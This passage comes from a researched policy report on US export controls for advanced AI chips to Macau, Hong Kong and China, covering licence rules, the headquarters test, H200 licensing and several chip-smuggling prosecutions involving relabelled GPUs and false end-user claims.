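Two provisions softened the change. A temporary general licence, valid until 7 April 2023, let foreign companies keep assembling, testing and distributing AI chips in Macau for customers elsewhere. Companies headquartered in Macau could not use it because it excluded companies from Country Group D:1. Under a savings clause, a server that was on a dock, aboard a ship or en route to a port on 17 January could still go to Macau without a licence if it left before 16 February. Goods still in a seller's warehouse did not qualify, even if the sales contract had been signed.

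Neither provision dealt with servers that Macau firms had already received. Their owners could keep them, but they now needed a US licence to sell one to another local firm, because the new requirement covers transfers "within" Macau. They had already needed a licence to take one to Zhuhai.

### Diversion and a semiconductor zone

BIS based the new licence requirements for chips and computers on Macau's status as a Special Administrative Region of China and on "the potential risk of diversion" of goods from there to the mainland. It did not cite a case, a company or a quantity of chips. For the end-use controls and the limits on US persons, BIS added that China had invested heavily in a special economic zone for developing semiconductors in Macau.

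The investment is a good reason to extend the rules on chip factories to Macau, since a factory there could otherwise have bought tools that BIS was denying to factories on the mainland. It has little to do with supercomputers, and BIS relied on the risk of diversion to justify extending the supercomputer rules.

BIS did not name the zone. It may have meant the cooperation zone on Hengqin, an island beside Macau, where Beijing's 2021 plans include chip design and testing. Hengqin is part of Zhuhai, a mainland city, so the October rule already covered most of that zone. If BIS meant Hengqin, extending the controls to Macau would mainly have stopped companies from using Macau addresses to supply it.

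Nine months later, BIS wrote in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that it had added Macau because of Macau's status and the potential risk of diversion. It did not mention the zone.

### Why Hong Kong was already covered

Hong Kong did not need a rule of its own, because BIS had stopped treating it as a separate destination in December 2020. Until that year, BIS had treated Hong Kong much less strictly than Macau. Hong Kong was in Country Group A:6, which made some licence exceptions available, and in BIS's most favourable tier for computer exports. BIS had put Macau two tiers lower in 1999.

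BIS's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) ended Hong Kong's separate treatment under US export controls. In May 2020 the Secretary of State had certified that the city no longer warranted separate treatment under US law. China imposed national security legislation on Hong Kong in June, and in July the President ordered agencies to end the separate treatment. BIS argued that the loss of autonomy increased the risk that sensitive technology would go to unauthorised users in China. It deleted Hong Kong from its country chart and moved the Hong Kong companies on the Entity List under the heading for China.

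The certification and the order concerned only Hong Kong. The United States had a separate law for Macau, the Macau Policy Act of 1999, and in January 2023 BIS still described US policy as supporting Macau's autonomy. As a result, the October 2022 controls covered Hong Kong from the first day, although it had been the more trusted of the two for two decades, while exporters could still send the same chips to Macau freely.

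In January 2023, BIS added Macau to particular controls rather than ending its separate status. It did the same in August 2023, when it imposed new nuclear controls on China and Macau. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that these also left Macau's status unchanged. This approach keeps the restrictions on Macau narrower than those on Hong Kong, but BIS has to remember to include Macau whenever it writes a new control for China.

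Because the EAR treat Macau as a separate destination from mainland China but Hong Kong as part of China, moving a server from Macau to Zhuhai is a reexport, while moving one from Hong Kong to Shenzhen is at most an in-country transfer. In either case, an unlicensed AI server has usually already created a licensing problem by arriving in Macau or Hong Kong.

Restricted goods still reach Hong Kong even though export controls treat it as part of China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 12 Hong Kong* (2025) describes the city as a hub for evading export controls and sanctions, through which restricted goods and technology flow to countries such as Russia and Iran. Investigators still have to find the goods, although a licence requirement gives them a clearer breach to pursue.

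### How far Macau fits as a transit hub

A good transit hub lets goods arrive, change hands and leave without much cost or attention. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) is about Chinese goods passing through other countries to acquire a different origin and evade tariffs, but much of its description would also apply to chips going into China. The advantages it finds in smaller jurisdictions include permissive free-zone rules, access to a strategic port, and bonded warehousing, where goods can wait without clearing customs. The Hinrich Foundation, which studies trade, puts more emphasis on the law and says that a hub that wants to stay in good standing must keep its trade controls up to date and enforce them.

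Macau has several of these features. It is a free port and a separate customs territory with no import duties or foreign exchange restrictions, according to *Foreign Trade*, a guide by its investment agency, IPIM. It is easy to set up a company there, and Zhuhai is a short drive away. China's Commerce Ministry said in December 2024 that the mainland had fully liberalised its goods trade with Macau, the Global Times reported.

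Macau's trade law lets goods move freely by default. Importers need a licence only for listed products and otherwise file a declaration. The WTO's *Macao, China Member profile* lists the categories as of its last review, including live animals, medicines, radio equipment, weapons and machines for making compact discs. Export licences serve similar purposes, such as public health, public security and compliance with international agreements. Neither the import nor the export description mentions dual-use computers. Macau has revised its product lists since that review, but a unilateral US licence requirement is not an international agreement, and nothing in the WTO's account suggests that a Macau customs officer could stop an AI server for lacking a US licence.

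*The changes to the Law on External Trade in Macau*, by the Macau lawyers Rato, Cortés and Salreta, explains that goods in transit needed only a simple declaration until a 2016 amendment introduced transit licences. Lawmakers were mainly concerned with drugs and left other goods to later legislation. The Macao SAR Government's *Related legislations* includes bans on transshipping certain chemicals and hazardous waste, so Macau has the legal means to control transit if it decides to.

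Macau's small size makes it a less likely route for diverting chips. The *Macau Food and Agricultural Import Regulations and Standards Report*, a 2018 guide for American food exporters, found that most of Macau's imports from countries other than China came through Hong Kong, because Macau's population was too small to support orders large enough for overseas suppliers. If AI servers take the same route, they reach Hong Kong, which already borders mainland China, and going on to Macau adds a stop. A few hundred servers might also go unnoticed among the electronics passing through Singapore or Hong Kong, but they would be an unusual purchase in Macau, whose economy depends mainly on casinos.

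Hong Kong also has far more room to store chips. About 600,000 of Nvidia's advanced AI chips were waiting there in early November 2026 while China withheld import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That backlog resulted from Chinese import policy and is not evidence of smuggling, but it suggests how much hardware Hong Kong's warehouses can hold. Macau would have suited small consignments better, and its main attraction was probably the three-month absence of a licence requirement.

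### Little public evidence of chips passing through Macau

Macau does not feature in the best-known US prosecutions over AI chips. In one typical case from November 2025, prosecutors charged four men with sending Nvidia chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand (Fortune, 2025). Macau was also not among the five countries that BIS named in November 2026 as having an "unacceptable risk of diversion" (*US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). But we can infer little about Macau from that list, because advanced chips had already needed a licence to go there for almost four years.

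The lack of prosecutions is also weak evidence that no chips were diverted. During the gap, a seller who shipped chips to Macau in good faith committed no offence. Any later offence, driving the chips to Zhuhai, would have taken place where US officials could not watch. A few such deliveries could easily have happened in late 2022 without leading to a US court case.

Trade statistics are unlikely to settle the question. A jump in Macau's computer imports in those months would be some evidence, but customs codes don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, and goods that only pass through Macau may not count as imports. A Macau address on the Entity List would be weak evidence by itself, since BIS lists companies for many kinds of trade and rarely describes the route the goods took.

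The case for adding Macau rests more on its legal position and geography than on known shipments, consistent with BIS's phrase "potential risk". The addition disrupted little legitimate trade, because Macau buys few such machines for itself. It also did little to stop a determined buyer. In January 2023 the new licence requirement for AI chips applied only to China and Macau, so a trading firm in Kuala Lumpur could order a server containing them without a licence.

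## Which buyers and countries needed a licence from 2023 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) next expanded the controls in October 2023, when it issued a rule applying the supercomputer and chip-factory controls to all of Country Group D:5. The rule took effect on 17 November, ten months after the bureau added Macau. It mattered more for countries such as Cambodia and Zimbabwe than for Russia and Iran, which are also in the group but were already under much wider US restrictions.

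For AI chips, BIS extended the licence requirement to any country in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6, which contain allies and other trusted partners. This covered Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. Israel is in D:4 but was exempt because it is also in A:6. BIS cited a "potential diversion concern", and its aim was more to see who was buying the chips than to block sales to countries such as Saudi Arabia. It generally reviewed applications for the covered countries outside D:5, except Macau, with a presumption of approval.

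BIS had drawn up these groups for other purposes, such as slowing the spread of missile technology. Malaysia and Thailand are in none of them, and Singapore is only in A:6, a group of trusted partners. Chips could therefore still go to all three countries without a licence.

The rule also covered more chips. BIS dropped the threshold for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which Nvidia had stayed below with two models for China, the A800 and H800. For weaker data-centre chips and powerful gaming cards, BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. A seller using it to ship to China or Macau must notify BIS and wait 25 days for any objection, while a shipment to Saudi Arabia needs no notice.

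### A Shanghai company's data centre in Malaysia

Until November 2023, a Chinese company could have AI chips delivered to its own data centre in Malaysia without a US licence. BIS then introduced the headquarters test, under which the need for a licence depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is based as well as where the chips are going.

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai owns a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur through a holding company in Singapore. In December 2023 the subsidiary orders 100 servers, each with eight H100s, for a data centre in Johor. The destination doesn't trigger a licence requirement, because Malaysia is not in the listed country groups. The supercomputer control doesn't apply either, because 800 chips are too few and the machine would be in Malaysia. The subsidiary is not on the Entity List. But the seller still needs a licence because the subsidiary's ultimate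 parent is in Shanghai, even though the holding company is in Singapore. BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. Section 744.23 gives nearly the same example, a cloud provider with a Chinese headquarters and a site abroad.

For chips made abroad, the test applies whether the Chinese-owned company is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee or the end user, according to the law-firm alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. The Shanghai company could not avoid the requirement by buying the servers itself and naming a Malaysian firm as the user.

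The table shows how the requirement for H100 servers spread, assuming that no other control applies.

| Buyer | From 21 October 2022 | From 17 January 2023 | From 17 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in Shanghai | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Company in Macau | None | Licence | Licence |
| Locally owned company in Saudi Arabia | None | None | Licence, with a presumption of approval |
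| Malaysian subsidiary of a Shanghai company | None | None | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Locally owned company in Malaysia | None | None | None |

### Why ownership became worth hiding

A locally owned company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand could buy any number of H100s without a licence, unless the seller knew that the chips would go on to China or another end-use or end-user control applied. Without a licence application, BIS had no more chance to vet the buyer than it had in Macau in late 2022.

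A Johor data centre with a parent company in Shanghai would thus probably be refused a licence for servers that a Malaysian-owned data centre there could order without one. A Chinese company could avoid the licence review by passing off its subsidiary as Malaysian, which was useful whether it meant to run the chips in Johor or send them on to China.

A lie about ownership is also harder to catch than a lie about location. An inspector who goes to Johor and counts the servers will find everything as declared if the order is false only about the shareholders. To catch the lie, a seller may have to trace a chain of holding companies through several countries' registers. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* advises exporters to do this before shipment, because neither the customer's address nor the location of its own headquarters shows who ultimately owns it.

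Some companies are hard to classify under the headquarters test in § 744.23, even when everyone involved is truthful. The test does not specify a percentage of shares, although another paragraph of the section refers to companies that are "majority-owned". A firm might have directors in Singapore, Chinese investors and one large Chinese customer. The ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, is disputed.

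### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. According to Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions risk, the rule sorted the world into three tiers. Close allies would have had nearly free access, D:5 countries and Macau would have stayed shut out, and most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, would have been in the middle tier. BIS planned to license a total of 790 million TPP through 2027 for each middle-tier country, or about 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP per chip. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that the rule would also have set the first US export controls on model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training.

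The rule would have let BIS review sales to large buyers in Malaysia, whoever owned them. It would have had less effect on small buyers, because an exception would have allowed each buyer in the middle tier about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, unless it had a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The order for 100 servers in Johor would have fitted within that limit, so a buyer of that size could still have avoided needing a licence by hiding a Chinese parent.

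Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier. Nvidia had also opposed it. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told Congress that he did not think the rule "worth replacing", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, when it also began to require licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and two other countries.

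### A year of doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule left it unclear whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips. The rule had moved the test for those chips from § 744.23 to § 742.6, as part of the new worldwide licence requirement. The February 2025 text of § 744.23 still applied the test to the weaker chips in 3A090.b, but no longer to those in 3A090.a, the class that includes the H100. A seller could read BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the "new compliance requirements" as permission to supply 3A090.a chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

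BIS answered more than a year later, on 31 May 2026. It said that the test dated from 2023 and so the pause had never covered it, and a spokesperson repeated this to Quartz (2026). Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that Beijing criticised the move but that lawyers saw it more as a clarification than as a new curb.

BIS's reading makes sense given the intent, since the administration had objected to the worldwide requirement but not to the older one. But a company that sold to a Chinese subsidiary in 2025 could reasonably answer that BIS had put both requirements in one paragraph and then announced a pause without separating them. The move may also have changed what the government has to prove, because § 744.23 binds only a seller with knowledge, whereas § 742.6 generally sets requirements by item and destination. BIS did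 not say in the guidance whether a seller would be in breach if the customer had lied about its parent.

Nobody has published a firm count of the chips exported through this loophole. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes the number as unclear. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* relays a claim that it was in the hundreds of thousands. The chips may have included Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is well ahead of any chip BIS has agreed to license for China.

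The guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice". At the July hearing Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, asked Kessler why Chinese companies could keep Blackwell chips that they might have obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should disclose the violation themselves, which Huizenga called talking in a circle. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the same hearing that the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List since October 2025. Without new listings, efforts to keep chips from Chinese firms abroad depended more on the headquarters test.

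### Licences for the H200

BIS left the rules for Chinese subsidiaries abroad unclear while it began to allow some chip sales to China itself. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow some sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and less advanced chips to case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X also qualifies for this review because it falls just within the limits on performance and memory bandwidth, but Blackwell chips do not.

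Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any US order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US customers. The conditions also cap exports to China and Macau at half of US sales.

Other conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must describe the security of the site and certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses. It must also give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries. The buyer must screen its own customers. If it rents out computing power, it needs BIS's permission to pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users.

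The independent laboratory that tests each shipment may check only a sample of the chips. Its test confirms that they are no more powerful than stated in the application, but it can't show where they go afterwards.

The policy covers only direct exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to bring its Taiwanese-made chips there for testing before sending them to China. The government collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the United States.

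BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. The cloud company in the earlier example could apply for H200s in Shanghai and have BIS judge the application on its merits, but BIS would presume denial if the company's Malaysian subsidiary applied for the same chips.

### Approvals and deliveries

BIS had expected the policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down the records, which run from December 2025 to May 2026. BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 AMD chips each for subsidiaries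 of ByteDance and Tencent. It also approved 43,000 chips for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

The records mark these licences "Approved, not shipped", and deliveries were slow. Kessler described exports of the H200 as "minimal" in July 2026. The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August, after China issued its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

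Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then several large Chinese internet companies had reportedly received about 10,000 H200s each, in addition to the stockpile of roughly 600,000 in Hong Kong. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with that stockpile, because selling 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would mean a price of $4,000 each, and an H200 costs several times that. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales or the stockpile estimate is too high.

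### Smuggling and the military risk

The administration defended legal sales mainly on commercial grounds. It argued that selling American chips to Chinese companies gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers less reason to catch up, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called this a "fantasy" at a House hearing in January 2026. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports partly support him, since China kept favouring its own chips when it had the choice.

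Legal sales might also reduce smuggling, because a company that can order H200s from Nvidia, with a warranty and technical support, has little reason to pay a broker for chips of uncertain origin. But this applies only to buyers who can get both governments' approval. Legal sales do not meet demand for Blackwell chips, which are not on offer, or demand from military users and companies on the Entity List, whom the licence conditions exclude. When Beijing holds back imports, even a buyer with US approval may turn to a broker again.

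Licensed trade can make smuggling harder to police. When every H200 in China was illegal, finding one was evidence of an offence, but now an investigator has to establish whether the chip came in under a licence. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* predicts that the government will need more resources to monitor licence conditions and will face more pressure to stop illicit purchases. The House committee alleged that Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with sales, though its announcement did not name them.

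The argument against legal sales is that a licensed chip adds as much computing power to China as a smuggled one. Pottinger warned that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, as The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported. BIS addresses this concern by banning military use, but the ban relies heavily on what buyers and exporters certify, and BIS itself argued in 2022 that military-civil fusion makes such assurances hard to trust. The Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD as Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon listed some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences.

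A licence at least gives BIS the buyer's name, the site and the number of chips, which it never gets from a smuggler. There have been too few sales so far to show whether they reduced smuggling, because Nvidia's deliveries were still minimal in July 2026 and had stopped by mid-November.

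## Brokers, false labels and small shipments

Chips can also reach China without a Chinese company setting up a subsidiary abroad. In three cases that US prosecutors brought in 2025 and 2026, brokers allegedly ordered Nvidia hardware from American suppliers and lied about who would receive it. One of the brokers has pleaded guilty. The cases involve far less money than the multibillion-dollar Super Micro server case, but the court papers describe in detail how the goods moved and how the schemes failed.

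### The Houston orders

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from Missouri City, Texas, founded Hao Global in 2014. The company was inactive until October 2024, when Hsu began ordering Nvidia chips from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News. By May 2025 he had ordered or tried to order $160.8 million worth and had paid $53 million. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The U.S. Department of Justice made the case public two months later as "Operation Gatekeeper" in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

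The seller was Lenovo, The Wire China reported. In the first deal Hsu paid $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips and go inside a server. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, so the deal looked like a domestic sale that needed no export licence. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November 2024 a courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Hsu's shipping papers listed them as "Computer Servers", a nearly accurate label that would also fit an ordinary web server.

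In January 2025 Hsu ordered another 300 baseboards, with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, for $55.6 million. The customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, but Hsu told Lenovo that the chips were for an AI company in Thailand. He and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions. BIS agents stopped the first 32 boards in Atlanta on 24 February.

The court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer that falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who has studied chip smuggling, asked whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. A dormant company that suddenly orders $160 million of chips is an unusual customer, but it is unclear how much of Hao Global's history Lenovo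 could see.

### Nvidia boards labelled as adapters

After the Atlanta stop, Hsu sent his purchases through warehouses around New York. O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), sworn by a BIS special agent, alleges that Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in Brooklyn, hired workers there to cover Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "Sandkyan", a brand that investigators believe is made up. One worker told agents that he had done this four or five times without learning why, but suspected that "it was not a good thing".

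The export filings matched the new labels. Between 12 March and 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company declared shipments as an "adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board". It left the ECCN field blank, stated that the goods needed no licence and gave the destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. The filings named a Colorado company as the American party behind the exports. When agents visited its address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. A bill of lading from the same period lists 23 "Sandkyan" pieces going to the Hong Kong logistics company.

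Exporters must electronically file accurate information for any shipment that is worth $2,500 or more or needs a licence. But the government relies on what the exporter or its agent enters. A search of the filings for 3A090 or 4A090 would not have found these shipments.

On 10 May 2025, agents learned from a tip that pallets of Nvidia GPUs were in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, an undercover agent watched two workers changing the labels, and one of the workers said the change was for "export purposes". BIS then removed goods worth more than $30 million.

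The intended recipients thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips, and they offered $1 million to get them back, according to Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), which another BIS agent swore against Benlin Yuan. Yuan runs a Virginia IT company with a parent company in Beijing. The complaint alleges that he sent employees to inspect the goods before the payment, agreed that they should not mention China, and helped prepare a false account of the customer for BIS. It also alleges that he told an employee not to attach fake labels to a separate shipment because they might cause problems.

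The $160 million in the government's announcement is the value of the chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export. Covering Katy News reported that prosecutors estimated about $50 million worth reached China. The Justice Department says the operation seized more than $50 million worth. Hsu paid only $53 million, although O'Neill puts his purchases at $60 million or more. If these figures are roughly right, much of the seized hardware came through other buyers. Evidence from the New Jersey warehouse supports this, since agents found an invoice there for 100 H200s sold to an Australian company and shipping papers from a Massachusetts retailer.

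Prosecutors charged Gong with conspiracy to smuggle and Yuan with conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act. Both pleaded not guilty. Hsu agreed to cooperate and faced up to ten years in prison on the smuggling charge. Sentencing was set for 18 February 2026.

The H200 policy change complicated the case against Gong and Yuan. President Trump announced it in December 2025, hours after the Justice Department made the charges public. Lawyers for one of the defendants argued that records of Trump's deliberations might help prove their client's innocence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material. He withdrew the order on 15 June 2026, the day the trial was due to start, and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia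 Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

Prosecutors replied that the 2025 exports had no licence. Their argument seems stronger, because even the relaxed policy requires a licence for every sale to China. But a jury may find it harder to see the harm in smuggling a chip that the government has since agreed to license.

### A property company in Tampa

The Florida case involves fewer chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that four men used Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal, to buy GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two of the men, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled Janford. A third, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips through his Alabama electronics company. Fortune, citing the indictment,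 reported that the group looked for customers in China before placing orders through Janford and another American company.

Prosecutors allege that 400 A100s reached China in two exports between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped one further export of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and another of 50 H200s. The four men allegedly lied about the destination, drew up fake contracts and received more than $3.89 million from China. None of them applied for a licence. The Justice Department's announcement does not explain how agents discovered the scheme.

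The charges include conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. The law presumes all four men innocent unless a court convicts them, and on 1 December 2026 EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* still described Janford's role as an allegation.

The ten "supercomputers" probably did not meet the legal definition of a supercomputer. If each held eight H100s, a common arrangement, the ten together would have had about 5.4 single-precision petaflops, less than 3 per cent of the EAR threshold. The prosecution did not depend on the definition, because any computer containing H100s requires a licence for export to China.

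### An order for 750 servers

In March 2026 prosecutors in Atlanta charged three men over a much larger order that never shipped. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged* describes an October 2023 order to a California hardware company for 750 servers worth about $170 million. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. Tommy Shad English, of Atlanta, allegedly placed the order in the name of a company in Thailand and signed a certificate that the servers were not destined for China. Prosecutors say he and his partners, Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and Matthew Kelly of New York, intended to send them there.

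English paid more than $20 million towards the order in January 2024. The scheme began to fail when the seller emailed him about a compliance review and he asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the thread. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In February the chipmaker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. English tried again in April, allegedly ordering 500 servers for a second Thai company and signing another certificate, but that deal also failed.

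The men's text messages are the main public evidence of what they intended. When Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that mentioned customers in China, Zheng told him to remove every reference to China because such references would draw the US government's attention. Kelly replied that he had already told others much the same. Zheng answered that "no one can hold it as evidence[] against us".

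All three are presumed innocent. Nvidia said in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the case showed its checks working, because the buyers failed them and received no GPUs. The failed order supports Nvidia's point, at least for cases where buyers copy a Chinese company into their emails. A seller who checked only for the customer's signature would have had two signed certificates on file. BIS would have had no application to review, because sales to Thai companies did not yet need a licence.

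### Shipments in public records

Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators discover. To look for others, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data from Southeast Asia, Chinese government records and company registers. In the trade data, it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is slightly more than the average price of one server in the Atlanta case.

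The Chinese government records cover a shorter period, from July 2025 to January 2026. In those months Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 per chip. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The chips were part of multimillion-dollar contracts and came through companies that C4ADS calls "uncredentialed", so a reader who looked only at the title or value of a contract could easily miss them. (The rest of the study concerns the ownership of Megaspeed.)

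C4ADS says that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. The procurement search covers only about six months, and both searches count only chips that are named in a document. The second limit probably matters more, because Hsu's "Computer Servers" and the "adapters" from New Jersey would not be counted however many years of records C4ADS searched.

Some traders do name the chip. In February and March 2025 a Malaysian logistics firm exported two consignments labelled "A100 GPU baseboard" and "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", according to All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group that traced them towards Chengdu. The firm had less reason to hide the name than an exporter in New Jersey, because it filed its declaration with Malaysian customs, not the US government. GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards, which the H100 is not, so the second label alone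 isn't enough to identify the contents.

The records could also overstate diversion. A customs entry is a trader's description of goods that researchers have not inspected, and a contract award doesn't prove that the supplier delivered. Some of the older chips may have entered China before the controls began. But licensed sales probably don't explain the university purchases, because the first H200s under the new policy did not arrive until August 2026.

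Other searches of procurement records have found the same pattern over different periods. In 2024 C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 documents with the New York Times and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. For the data company WireScreen, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government records and traced a network of 374 companies. Some notices on official military procurement channels openly named Nvidia products. Costello concluded that the controls had caused friction and shortages without ending the military's access. WireScreen also found that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for chips including the A100 and H100 between November 2025 and May 2026, a period that extends beyond the one C4ADS covered.

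These searches are better evidence that the trade continues than of its size. At the prices above, the shipments C4ADS found would amount to roughly 450 to 600 chips, compared with the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

### Adding up the parts of a supercomputer

It takes about 3,000 H100s, or 374 full baseboards, to reach the legal threshold for a supercomputer. Hsu's first order was about a sixth of that. At that order's price, the $50 million of chips that reportedly reached China would be about 2,200 chips, also below the threshold. If the average shipment in C4ADS's trade data was one eight-chip server, a buyer would need about 374 shipments to reach it. The Atlanta order is an exception, since 600 servers with eight H100s each would have exceeded the threshold. Brokers may be handling larger volumes too. Federal authorities have arrested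 the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

Investigators don't have to make this calculation for the advanced chips themselves. The charge against Yuan cites § 742.6, which covers those chips, and does not cite the supercomputer control in § 744.23.

Shipments of the supercomputer's other parts need to be considered together. Most of the Houston goods were baseboards, which are useless until someone installs them in servers with ordinary processors, memory and power supplies, and networks the servers together. A buyer in China can order many of those parts separately from sellers who know nothing about the supercomputer and label their goods truthfully. The customs form for such a shipment doesn't mention the baseboards that arrived through Singapore the month before.

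In the Houston case, the companies that handled the chips each had only part of the information. Lenovo knew what it had sold but had a false account of the user. The logistics company that ran the warehouse received orders listing the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. The shipping company saw goods described as "adapters" and instructions from someone in Hong Kong. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends stricter and more consistent checks on intermediaries, and asks chipmakers to verify that their products reach only authorised buyers. Those checks would help most with the chips themselves, because a maker of memory or power supplies has far more customers to follow and much less reason to suspect any of them.

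Nvidia disputes that smuggling on this scale helps China much. A spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", and that Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, agreed that such schemes are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips used to develop the most advanced AI. But he said research institutions and military users generally run simulations on smaller clusters. The purchases C4ADS found fit his description, since they were small and most of the buyers had defence ties.

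Nvidia also says China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. That may be true of the total supply, but procurement notices in Costello's study show that some military buyers still asked for Nvidia's products by name.

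## The Super Micro server case

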